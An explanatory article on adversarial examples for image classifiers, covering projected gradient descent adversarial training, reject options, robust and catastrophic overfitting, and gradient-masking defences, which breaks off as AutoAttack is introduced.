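# Adversarial Training with Projected Gradient Descent, and Reject Options Built on It

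## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean for a classifier to reject an input?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". A change too small for a person to notice is often enough to turn a correct label into a wrong one. The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds such altered pictures to the training data. It makes attacks harder, but many still succeed, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Researchers have therefore given these models a reject option, which lets them return "don't know" instead of a label. How much this helps depends largely on what an attacker who knows about the option can do.

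### From pixels to probabilities

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes files that store each number as one byte. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

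A neural classifier passes this list, written x, through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the adjustable numbers in those layers, the parameters θ. The last layer produces one score z per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If a three-class model outputs 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, it predicts the first class with confidence 0.55.

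Training also needs a measure of how wrong an output is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class y:

L(θ, x, y) = −ln p_y

In the three-class example, the loss is about 0.60 if the first class is correct and about 1.90 if the third is. The loss falls towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

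To reduce the loss, the training program computes its gradient with respect to the parameters, which has one number per parameter giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. It then moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction. The same calculation, with the parameters held fixed, yields a gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one number per pixel value. If the number is positive, slightly increasing that pixel value raises the loss, and if it is negative, slightly decreasing the value does. Training has little use for this second gradient, but an attacker can use it to decide which way to change each pixel value.

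### Budgets and attackers

Any claim that a model resists attack needs a threat model, a statement of which attacks count. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They point out that without a threat model, either no experiment could fairly contradict the claim or any experiment could contradict it.

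The goal may be a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or simply any wrong label (an untargeted one). As for capabilities, the attacker normally adds a perturbation δ to the image, and the perturbation budget ε caps its size. Two ways of measuring size dominate:

‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²)

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, treating each pixel value as a coordinate.

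The usual l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that each colour value can move by at most 8 steps on the original 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 250 can go down to 242 but up only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker can change all 3,072 values at once. If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the l2 length of the change is about 1.74, well above the usual l2 budget of 0.5 for the same images. An l2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only about 2 steps, but could instead move a single value by 127. The two budgets therefore allow rather different attacks, and resistance to one does not establish resistance to the other.

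These figures are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses both for CIFAR-10 and reduces the l-infinity budget to 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. All such limits are meant to be small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still trains with a budget of 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded, as well as with a half and a quarter of that.

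Attackers also differ in what they know. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) lists what a white-box attacker knows as the architecture, the parameters, the defence mechanism, the loss function and the gradients. This attacker cannot alter the training data or the parameters. Few real attackers know so much, but Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that they do, following a principle cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

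The norm is the weak point of this scheme. A real attacker may rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign, and someone disguising a malicious program does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a necessary test because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

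### The first attacks and the first defences

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change, in l2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation routine. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. They got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label every photograph in one set an ostrich. The networks withstood random noise much better. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size left none. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images. Szegedy and colleagues also tried mixing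 adversarial examples into the training data, which modestly reduced ordinary test error, but their search was too slow for this to be practical on a large scale.

A much faster attack followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the input gradient once, kept only its signs, and moved every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

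x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

They called this the fast gradient sign method. In its best-known illustration, a classifier labels a picture of a panda a "gibbon" after a change about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the illustration.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why such small steps matter, based on a model whose score is a weighted sum w·x of its n inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves further. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, it is about 96 times the average size of a weight. With randomly chosen signs, most of the contributions would cancel, and the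 typical shift would be less than twice the size of a weight (if the weights are of similar size). This explains why random noise is harmless, but the argument may not describe deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave between an image and its adversarial version and found them less linear in that direction than in a random one. This contradicts the argument's assumption of linearity, although the attack still works.

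The one-step attack needs only one gradient, which also made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of two losses, one on the ordinary image and one on its attacked version, recomputing the attack as the parameters changed. They tested this on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.25 on the pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate to 89.4% for a normally trained network and 17.9% for an adversarially trained one. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

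Much of this resistance held only against the attack used in training. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that training on one-step examples can distort the loss close to each image, so that the gradient there points the wrong way. An attacker can get around the distortion by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues treated the one-step method as a crude attempt to find the worst perturbation within the budget. They replaced it in training with a stronger, multi-step search called projected gradient descent (PGD).

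### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Two figures describe a classifier in this field. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation of a 3,072-number image, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers report the share of images that the classifier still gets right under the attacks they tried. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. The top entry in an early version of Croce and colleagues' ranking had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. An additional attack lowered the robust accuracy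 only to 66.56%, but new attacks on other defences have lowered it to almost zero. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used to measure it.

Nearly all the numbers come from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, partly because adversarial training must attack every image repeatedly, which is more manageable with small images. Even so, *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), which worked mostly with CIFAR-10, gives no standard deviations for its larger networks because repeating the training would have taken too much computation. Widely used datasets also make results easier to compare. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) chose CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because shared benchmarks and ready-made defended models exist for them. MNIST is the easier of the two main datasets. Its pixels are nearly all black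 or white, so a perturbation budget of 0.25 leaves the digits legible, and success on MNIST is weak evidence of success on photographs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that attacks at 8/255 are easy to detect and become easier to detect as images get larger. It concluded that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over well to higher resolutions.

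### The option to decline

An ordinary classifier always returns a label, even for an image unlike anything in its training data. A classifier with a reject option has a second component, the rejector, which decides whether the label goes out at all. In the simplest version the rejector compares the confidence with a threshold t, as Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, set out:

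if max_i p_i < t, return "don't know"; otherwise return the predicted class

With the output of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the model accepts its prediction at a threshold of 0.5 and rejects it at 0.6.

The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with a rejection. C. K. Chow worked out the rule in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a correct one, and λ, between 0 and 1, for a rejection, perhaps to account for the time of the person who must look at the image instead. Returning the most probable class then has an expected penalty of 1 − max_i p_i. The model should reject when this exceeds λ, so the threshold on max_i p_i is 1 − λ. In the example, a guess has an expected penalty of 0.45, so the model should reject if λ is 0.4 and guess if λ is 0.5.

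Declining to label an input can be safer than labelling it. In medical diagnosis, a wrong answer may do serious harm, while a rejected case goes to a doctor, who would have seen it anyway without the machine. But rejecting inputs lowers coverage, the share of inputs on which the model returns a label. A model that rejects everything makes no errors but is useless, so the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats accuracy and coverage as competing goals. On easy data, the loss of coverage can be small. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) shows a network that, with a suitable threshold, keeps around 90% of MNIST images and classifies all of those correctly.

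That experiment involved no attacker, however, and Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input. It may be ambiguous, meaning it lies where classes overlap, like a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. Or it may be novel, meaning it is too unlike the training data for the model to be reliable. They count adversarial examples as novel. A standard classifier learns to tell classes apart, not to recognize unusual inputs, so its confidence mainly reflects ambiguity.

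Early experiments support this. When the one-step attack fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' normally trained MNIST network, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, at least 94% of those errors must have passed a threshold of 0.6. Adversarial training reduced the average to 81.4%, but more than half of the remaining errors must still have passed that threshold, even though the attack was not designed to get past a rejector.

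## How does adversarial training with projected gradient descent work?

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average loss after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the perturbation budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as a single objective:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

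Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation describes an attack, which searches for the perturbation that maximises the loss on one image while the parameters stay fixed. The outer minimisation describes training, which changes the parameters to lower the average of these worst-case losses. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems of this sort to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald from 1939 onwards.

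The main appeal of the objective is that it isn't tied to a particular attack. If the highest loss within the budget is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the model gives the correct class more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for a network of useful size, so adversarial training depends on an attack that comes close to it.

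### The attack

The fast gradient sign method tries to reach the maximum in one step of size ε. This works well if the loss rises along a nearly straight slope, but a network's loss can bend within the budget. PGD takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under an l-infinity budget this is easy. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, the program sets it to the nearer limit. It also clips every value to the valid range from 0 to 1. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

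PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget because training can distort the gradient at the image itself. An attacker may run PGD from several starting points and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from using several starting points per image during training, because each image gets a new starting point the next time it comes up.

An l2 budget changes both the step and the projection. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, divide the gradient by its length instead of taking its signs, so α sets the length of the step. If the whole perturbation becomes longer than ε, they scale it down to length ε.

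### An example by hand

Take a classifier with only two inputs and the score

f(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.4

The model predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. The example (0.5, 0.5) has a positive label and a score of 2 − 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the prediction is correct with a margin of 0.1. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.03. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the attacker decreases the first input, which has a positive weight, and increases the second, which has a negative weight. With steps of 0.01 and no random start, PGD proceeds as follows.

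| Step | Point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.03 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | −0.04 |
| 3 | (0.47, 0.53) | −0.11 |
| 4, before projection | (0.46, 0.54) | −0.18 |
| 4, after projection | (0.47, 0.53) | −0.11 |

The prediction becomes wrong at the second step. The third reaches a corner of the budget, and the projection undoes the fourth. In total the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.03 × 7 = 0.21. For this classifier the corner is the exact maximum, and a single step of 0.03 would have found it, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. (With an l2 budget of 0.03, the fall would be 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, since the weight vector has length 5.)

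Training then updates the classifier using the loss at the attacked point. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a positive example is ln(1 + e^(−f)). One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, the factor that scales each change to the parameters, moves the weights to about 4.025 and −2.972 and the bias to −0.347. The score at the attacked corner rises from −0.11 to −0.03. A second step raises it to about 0.05, after which no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. The first step also lowers the sum of the weights' sizes slightly, from 7 to 6.997, and this sum determines how far the attacker can lower the score. An ordinary training step at the unperturbed input would also have raised the score, but it would have left the sum at exactly 7.

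### The training loop

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the procedure in pseudocode. With a random start and the usual batches of images, it runs like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, often 128 at a time.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation, with every pixel value's change drawn evenly from −ε to ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed images, keeping the parameters fixed, and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
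4. Project the result back into the budget and clip it to valid pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken N steps.
6. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, and use its gradient with respect to the parameters to update the model.
7. Discard the perturbations and continue with the next batch.

A training run often lasts 100 to 200 epochs, or passes through all the training images. Each pass needs new perturbations because the model's parameters have changed, and the old perturbations may no longer fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, but this version uses only attacked ones.

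### Danskin's theorem

Step 6 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters that the step is about to change. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss on one image within the budget. If the loss has a continuous gradient in θ and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

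∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the parameters may shift the worst perturbation, δ*, slightly. But because δ* maximizes the loss, this shift has a negligible effect on the loss compared with the direct effect of the parameter change. In the example above, the worst corner does not move.

Real networks do not meet these conditions. Many contain units that return zero for negative inputs (ReLUs), and the gradient jumps where such a unit switches on. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on such a point. PGD may also find only a local maximum, but they point out that this is still the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the update should at least help against those. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply and relies on the good results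 in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a misleading gradient for the parameters, and notes that people generally stop the inner search early.

Even a perfect attack would not guarantee that a training step lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues had drawn from Danskin's theorem. It shows that following the gradient at an exactly optimal perturbation can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. This can happen when two perturbations tie for the highest loss, because an update that lowers the loss on one may raise it on the other, and so raise the maximum. Danskin's theorem covers ties, but only by considering all the tied perturbations,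 and PGD supplies one. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected method, but they also report that plain PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's values), which current theory cannot explain. The theorem makes PGD training plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

### The original experiments

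Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a much larger residual network on CIFAR-10. They then attacked each with full knowledge of its parameters.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps in training | 40 | 7 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 2/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under the one-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
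| Accuracy under the hardest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The hardest PGD attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 random starts, and the one on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps. With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% but a robust accuracy of only 3.5%. Adversarial training greatly raised robust accuracy and somewhat lowered clean accuracy, but more than half of the test photographs were still open to attack. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The attack was less effective when the attacker had to prepare the images on a separately trained copy of the network, and 64.2% were then classified correctly.

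The MNIST network succeeded partly because its first layer compared every pixel with a few thresholds. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the layer's 32 filters did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. If a pixel is far enough below a threshold, no change within the budget can push it over. This helps much more with handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, than with photographs. When the researchers built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

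To test whether PGD comes close to the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses for any one image were close together, with no outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation budget. There seem to be many different perturbations that are almost equally harmful, and PGD finds one of them from nearly any starting point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a model trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that PGD does not find.

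The conjecture has held up reasonably well as a guide to training, but less well as a guide to measuring robustness. Points with similar losses can lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and on MNIST, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Other attacks find still more errors. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 54.17% of the images correctly under 50-step PGD but 50.49% under AutoAttack.

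PGD training needs larger networks than ordinary training does. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Ordinary training produced accurate classifiers even at small sizes, but after PGD training the small networks gave every image the same label. The likely reason is that the boundary between classes must avoid a whole box around each image, not just a point, which requires a more complicated shape than a small network can represent. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%. With ordinary training, the same widening added only 2.5 points of clean accuracy.

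### Settings and cost

Researchers have largely settled on the same settings for CIFAR-10. Both *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) use ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 2.5 times the budget, more than enough for a pixel value to cross from one limit to the other. This matches the default of the software that Goodwin and colleagues used, which sets the step size to 2.5 · ε/N. Mądry and colleagues' seven steps covered only 1.75 times the budget. With much smaller steps, the attack may stop before it reaches a harmful perturbation, and with much larger ones it jumps over the bends in the loss that PGD is meant to follow. The computation needed for larger images forces compromises, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment* takes only two steps per image on ImageNet.

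For the outer minimisation, both works also start the learning rate at 0.1 and divide it by ten twice, for instance at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. Both set weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, to 0.0005.

The attack accounts for most of the computing time. Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per batch, while N-step PGD training needs N for the attack and one more to update the parameters. Goodwin and colleagues timed the training of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with two graphics processors. Ordinary training took 1.2 hours, one-step training 2.9 hours and seven-step training 9.1 hours, or 7.4 times as long as ordinary training. On larger images, the ratio was also about 7.

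Choices unrelated to the attack can affect total training time even more. Wong and colleagues estimated that Mądry and colleagues' original code would take about 83 hours on their own machine. They switched to a smaller network, lower numerical precision for part of the arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run. With these changes, seven-step PGD training reached a robust accuracy of 45% in ten epochs, which took 17.5 minutes. Using one step instead of seven cut the time to 6.3 minutes.

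### Robust overfitting

Training for longer rarely does harm in ordinary deep learning, but it can in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* by training well past the usual stopping point. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of 200 epochs. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, though accuracy swung widely from epoch to epoch.

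Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images fell even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling and clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. The drop in robust accuracy is therefore easy to miss, because it can be detected only by attacking images outside the training set.

Rice and colleagues' remedy was to stop early. They set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the version of the model that did best. For a smaller, 18-layer network, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% of the best version in the whole run. Early stopping also changed the standing of competing methods. TRADES, a modified training objective, had seemed to be a clear advance with a robust accuracy of 56.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped early and tested with the same network and attack, reached 57.7%. (In that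 comparison, Rice and colleagues picked the best version using the test set.)

None of the standard remedies for overfitting did better alone than early stopping. With the best strength of weight decay tested, the 18-layer network still ended at 44.8% robust accuracy. Blanking out random patches of the training images gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't prevent it. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

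The cause of robust overfitting is still disputed. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the effect is severe at a budget of 8/255 and much weaker at 2/255, so it seems to depend on how hard the attacked images are to fit. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists memorisation of such images among the suspected causes, and counts robust overfitting as a central failure of the method that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues instead that the objective may be at fault. It has the attacker maximise the margin of misclassification directly, while the training step still minimises an ordinary loss, and reports that robust overfitting disappears. If this holds up more widely, the shared loss in Mądry and colleagues' formula, though convenient,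 would also be a weakness.

### The collapse of one-step training

Training on one-step examples takes much less compute than training on PGD examples, but it can produce a network that resists only the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found this with their wide CIFAR-10 network. After training on one-step examples, it classified 95.1% of the test images correctly under the one-step attack and 0.0% under PGD.

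Wong and colleagues found that the failure comes suddenly, within a couple of epochs, in a model that was reasonably robust until then. They named it catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it shows up even on the training images when they are attacked with PGD. Their remedy was a random start. With a step of 10/255, one-step training then reached a robust accuracy of 46.06% in 12 minutes. They described this as equal to PGD training, but in the same comparison seven-step training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. The remedy also depended on the step size, and a step of 16/255 brought robust accuracy back to zero.

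Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. A one-step attack from the original image moves almost every pixel value by exactly ε, so the model never sees the perturbations in between. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *SORA*. After a collapse in training with a budget of 8/255, their model did well against one-step attacks of size 6/255 but badly against much smaller ones of 2/255. It was robust in the regions where the training attack landed but not in the space around them.

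*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes the importance of variety. It argues that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. This would explain why random starts help less as the perturbation budget grows. At a budget of 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

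Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined this collapse by repeating one-step training and saving the model every few batches. Robust accuracy on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, with most of the fall in only 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from a robust version of the model to a collapsed one. Along the way, robust accuracy fell by about 70% but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, so minimizing the loss would do almost nothing to restore robustness.

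Both recent works propose a fix based on their diagnosis. Pan keeps a running average of the parameters, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse, and returns the model to this average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. These resets reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none. However, the method needs extra terms in the loss, because in plain one-step training the average eventually drifts too. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients at the start and end of the step, which training already computes. In one run, these gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before robust accuracy fell. Their training method, SORA, shortens the attack's steps when this happens and also varies their size at random.

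### Current practice

PGD remains the standard choice. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) uses PGD training as its reference point for robustness and aims to reduce its computation by running the full attack only on selected images. The largest recent comparison, by Pan and Yao, also supports PGD, with one addition to the original method. They trained the same 18-layer network with more than twenty methods, for 100 epochs and without extra data, and kept the version that did best on held-out images under ten-step PGD. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over three runs. The last two rows are one-step methods with better starting perturbations or extra terms in the loss.

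| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| Plain one-step | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 1,824 s |

Weight averaging means testing a running average of the parameters instead of their latest values. It added about 6 points of robust accuracy and took about 1% more time, but lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. There seems to be little reason to leave it out. The best one-step methods come within a point or two of averaged PGD's robust accuracy in well under half the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, LIET finished slightly ahead, with 19.88% against 19.77%. Pan's later method with resets reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, nearly matching averaged PGD in roughly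 half the time.

One-step training is thus a sensible choice when computing time is short, provided that the model is checked against PGD throughout training. A method that works on one dataset may do poorly on another. NuAT, another one-step method, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where averaged PGD reached 26.90%. Results can also vary between runs. A method called ELLE had a standard deviation of 25 points across its three CIFAR-10 runs, while averaged PGD varied by less than a quarter of a point on all three datasets.

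Pan and Yao also used label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct class a probability below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Their setting of 0.4 is strong, so even a model that fits its training data perfectly should not be very confident. Anyone adding a confidence threshold to such a model needs to allow for this.

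## Why did this training become the baseline for other defences?

PGD adversarial training was one of many defences proposed in 2017 and 2018, and several rivals had better published scores. Many of those scores collapsed once someone designed an attack for that specific defence. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's score fell by only three points between 2017 and 2020, which is the main reason researchers still measure new defences against PGD training.

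### Gradient masking

A defence may leave the adversarial examples near an image in place but spoil the input gradient that PGD follows, so that the attack cannot find them. This is called gradient masking, and a test that uses only PGD cannot distinguish it from real robustness, in which the defence removes those examples.

Thermometer encoding is a simple case. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like mercury rising past the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, every value between 0.6 and 0.7, such as 0.68, becomes 1111110000. Tiny changes to the pixel therefore don't change the network's input, so the gradient is zero. But an attacker who raises the value by 0.03, to 0.71, changes the code to 1111111000. The attacker can still change the network's input, and only lacks a useful gradient for finding which changes do harm.

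Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The defences' designers had argued, but not proved, that they resisted white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the designers had chosen.

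Their methods depended on how the defence spoiled the gradient. Where the gradient was missing or wrong, they ran the real defence forwards but replaced the part responsible with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, this meant replacing each sudden jump with a ramp. Where the defence made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Ten were enough for a defence that switched off neurons at random. Some defences clean up the image in a long internal loop, and the gradient can vanish or explode as it passes back through the repetitions. For these, the attacker can search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

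The results below are for a budget of 0.031. The defence with random resizing was tested on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |

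The designers of the random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient made it quite practical.

Only two of the nine defences did not mask gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate any of the claims made for it. The other, cascade adversarial training, reached about 15% at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training reached over 70%. Adding PixelDefend to PGD training made it no more robust, and adding thermometer encoding reduced accuracy under attack to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves alone. Thermometer encoding's designers had trained the combination against their own weak attack, so the network had never learned to withstand a strong one.

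Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of gradient masking. One-step attacks may succeed more often than multi-step attacks, or attacks without access to gradients more often than attacks with it. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. Allowing larger perturbations may not increase the success rate, and even unlimited perturbations may leave some images correctly classified, although an attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed. Tests of thermometer encoding had already shown the second symptom, because adversarial examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Mądry and colleagues had checked their own network for all of these symptoms.

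### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes an expert a lot of time. Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting settings, so they introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

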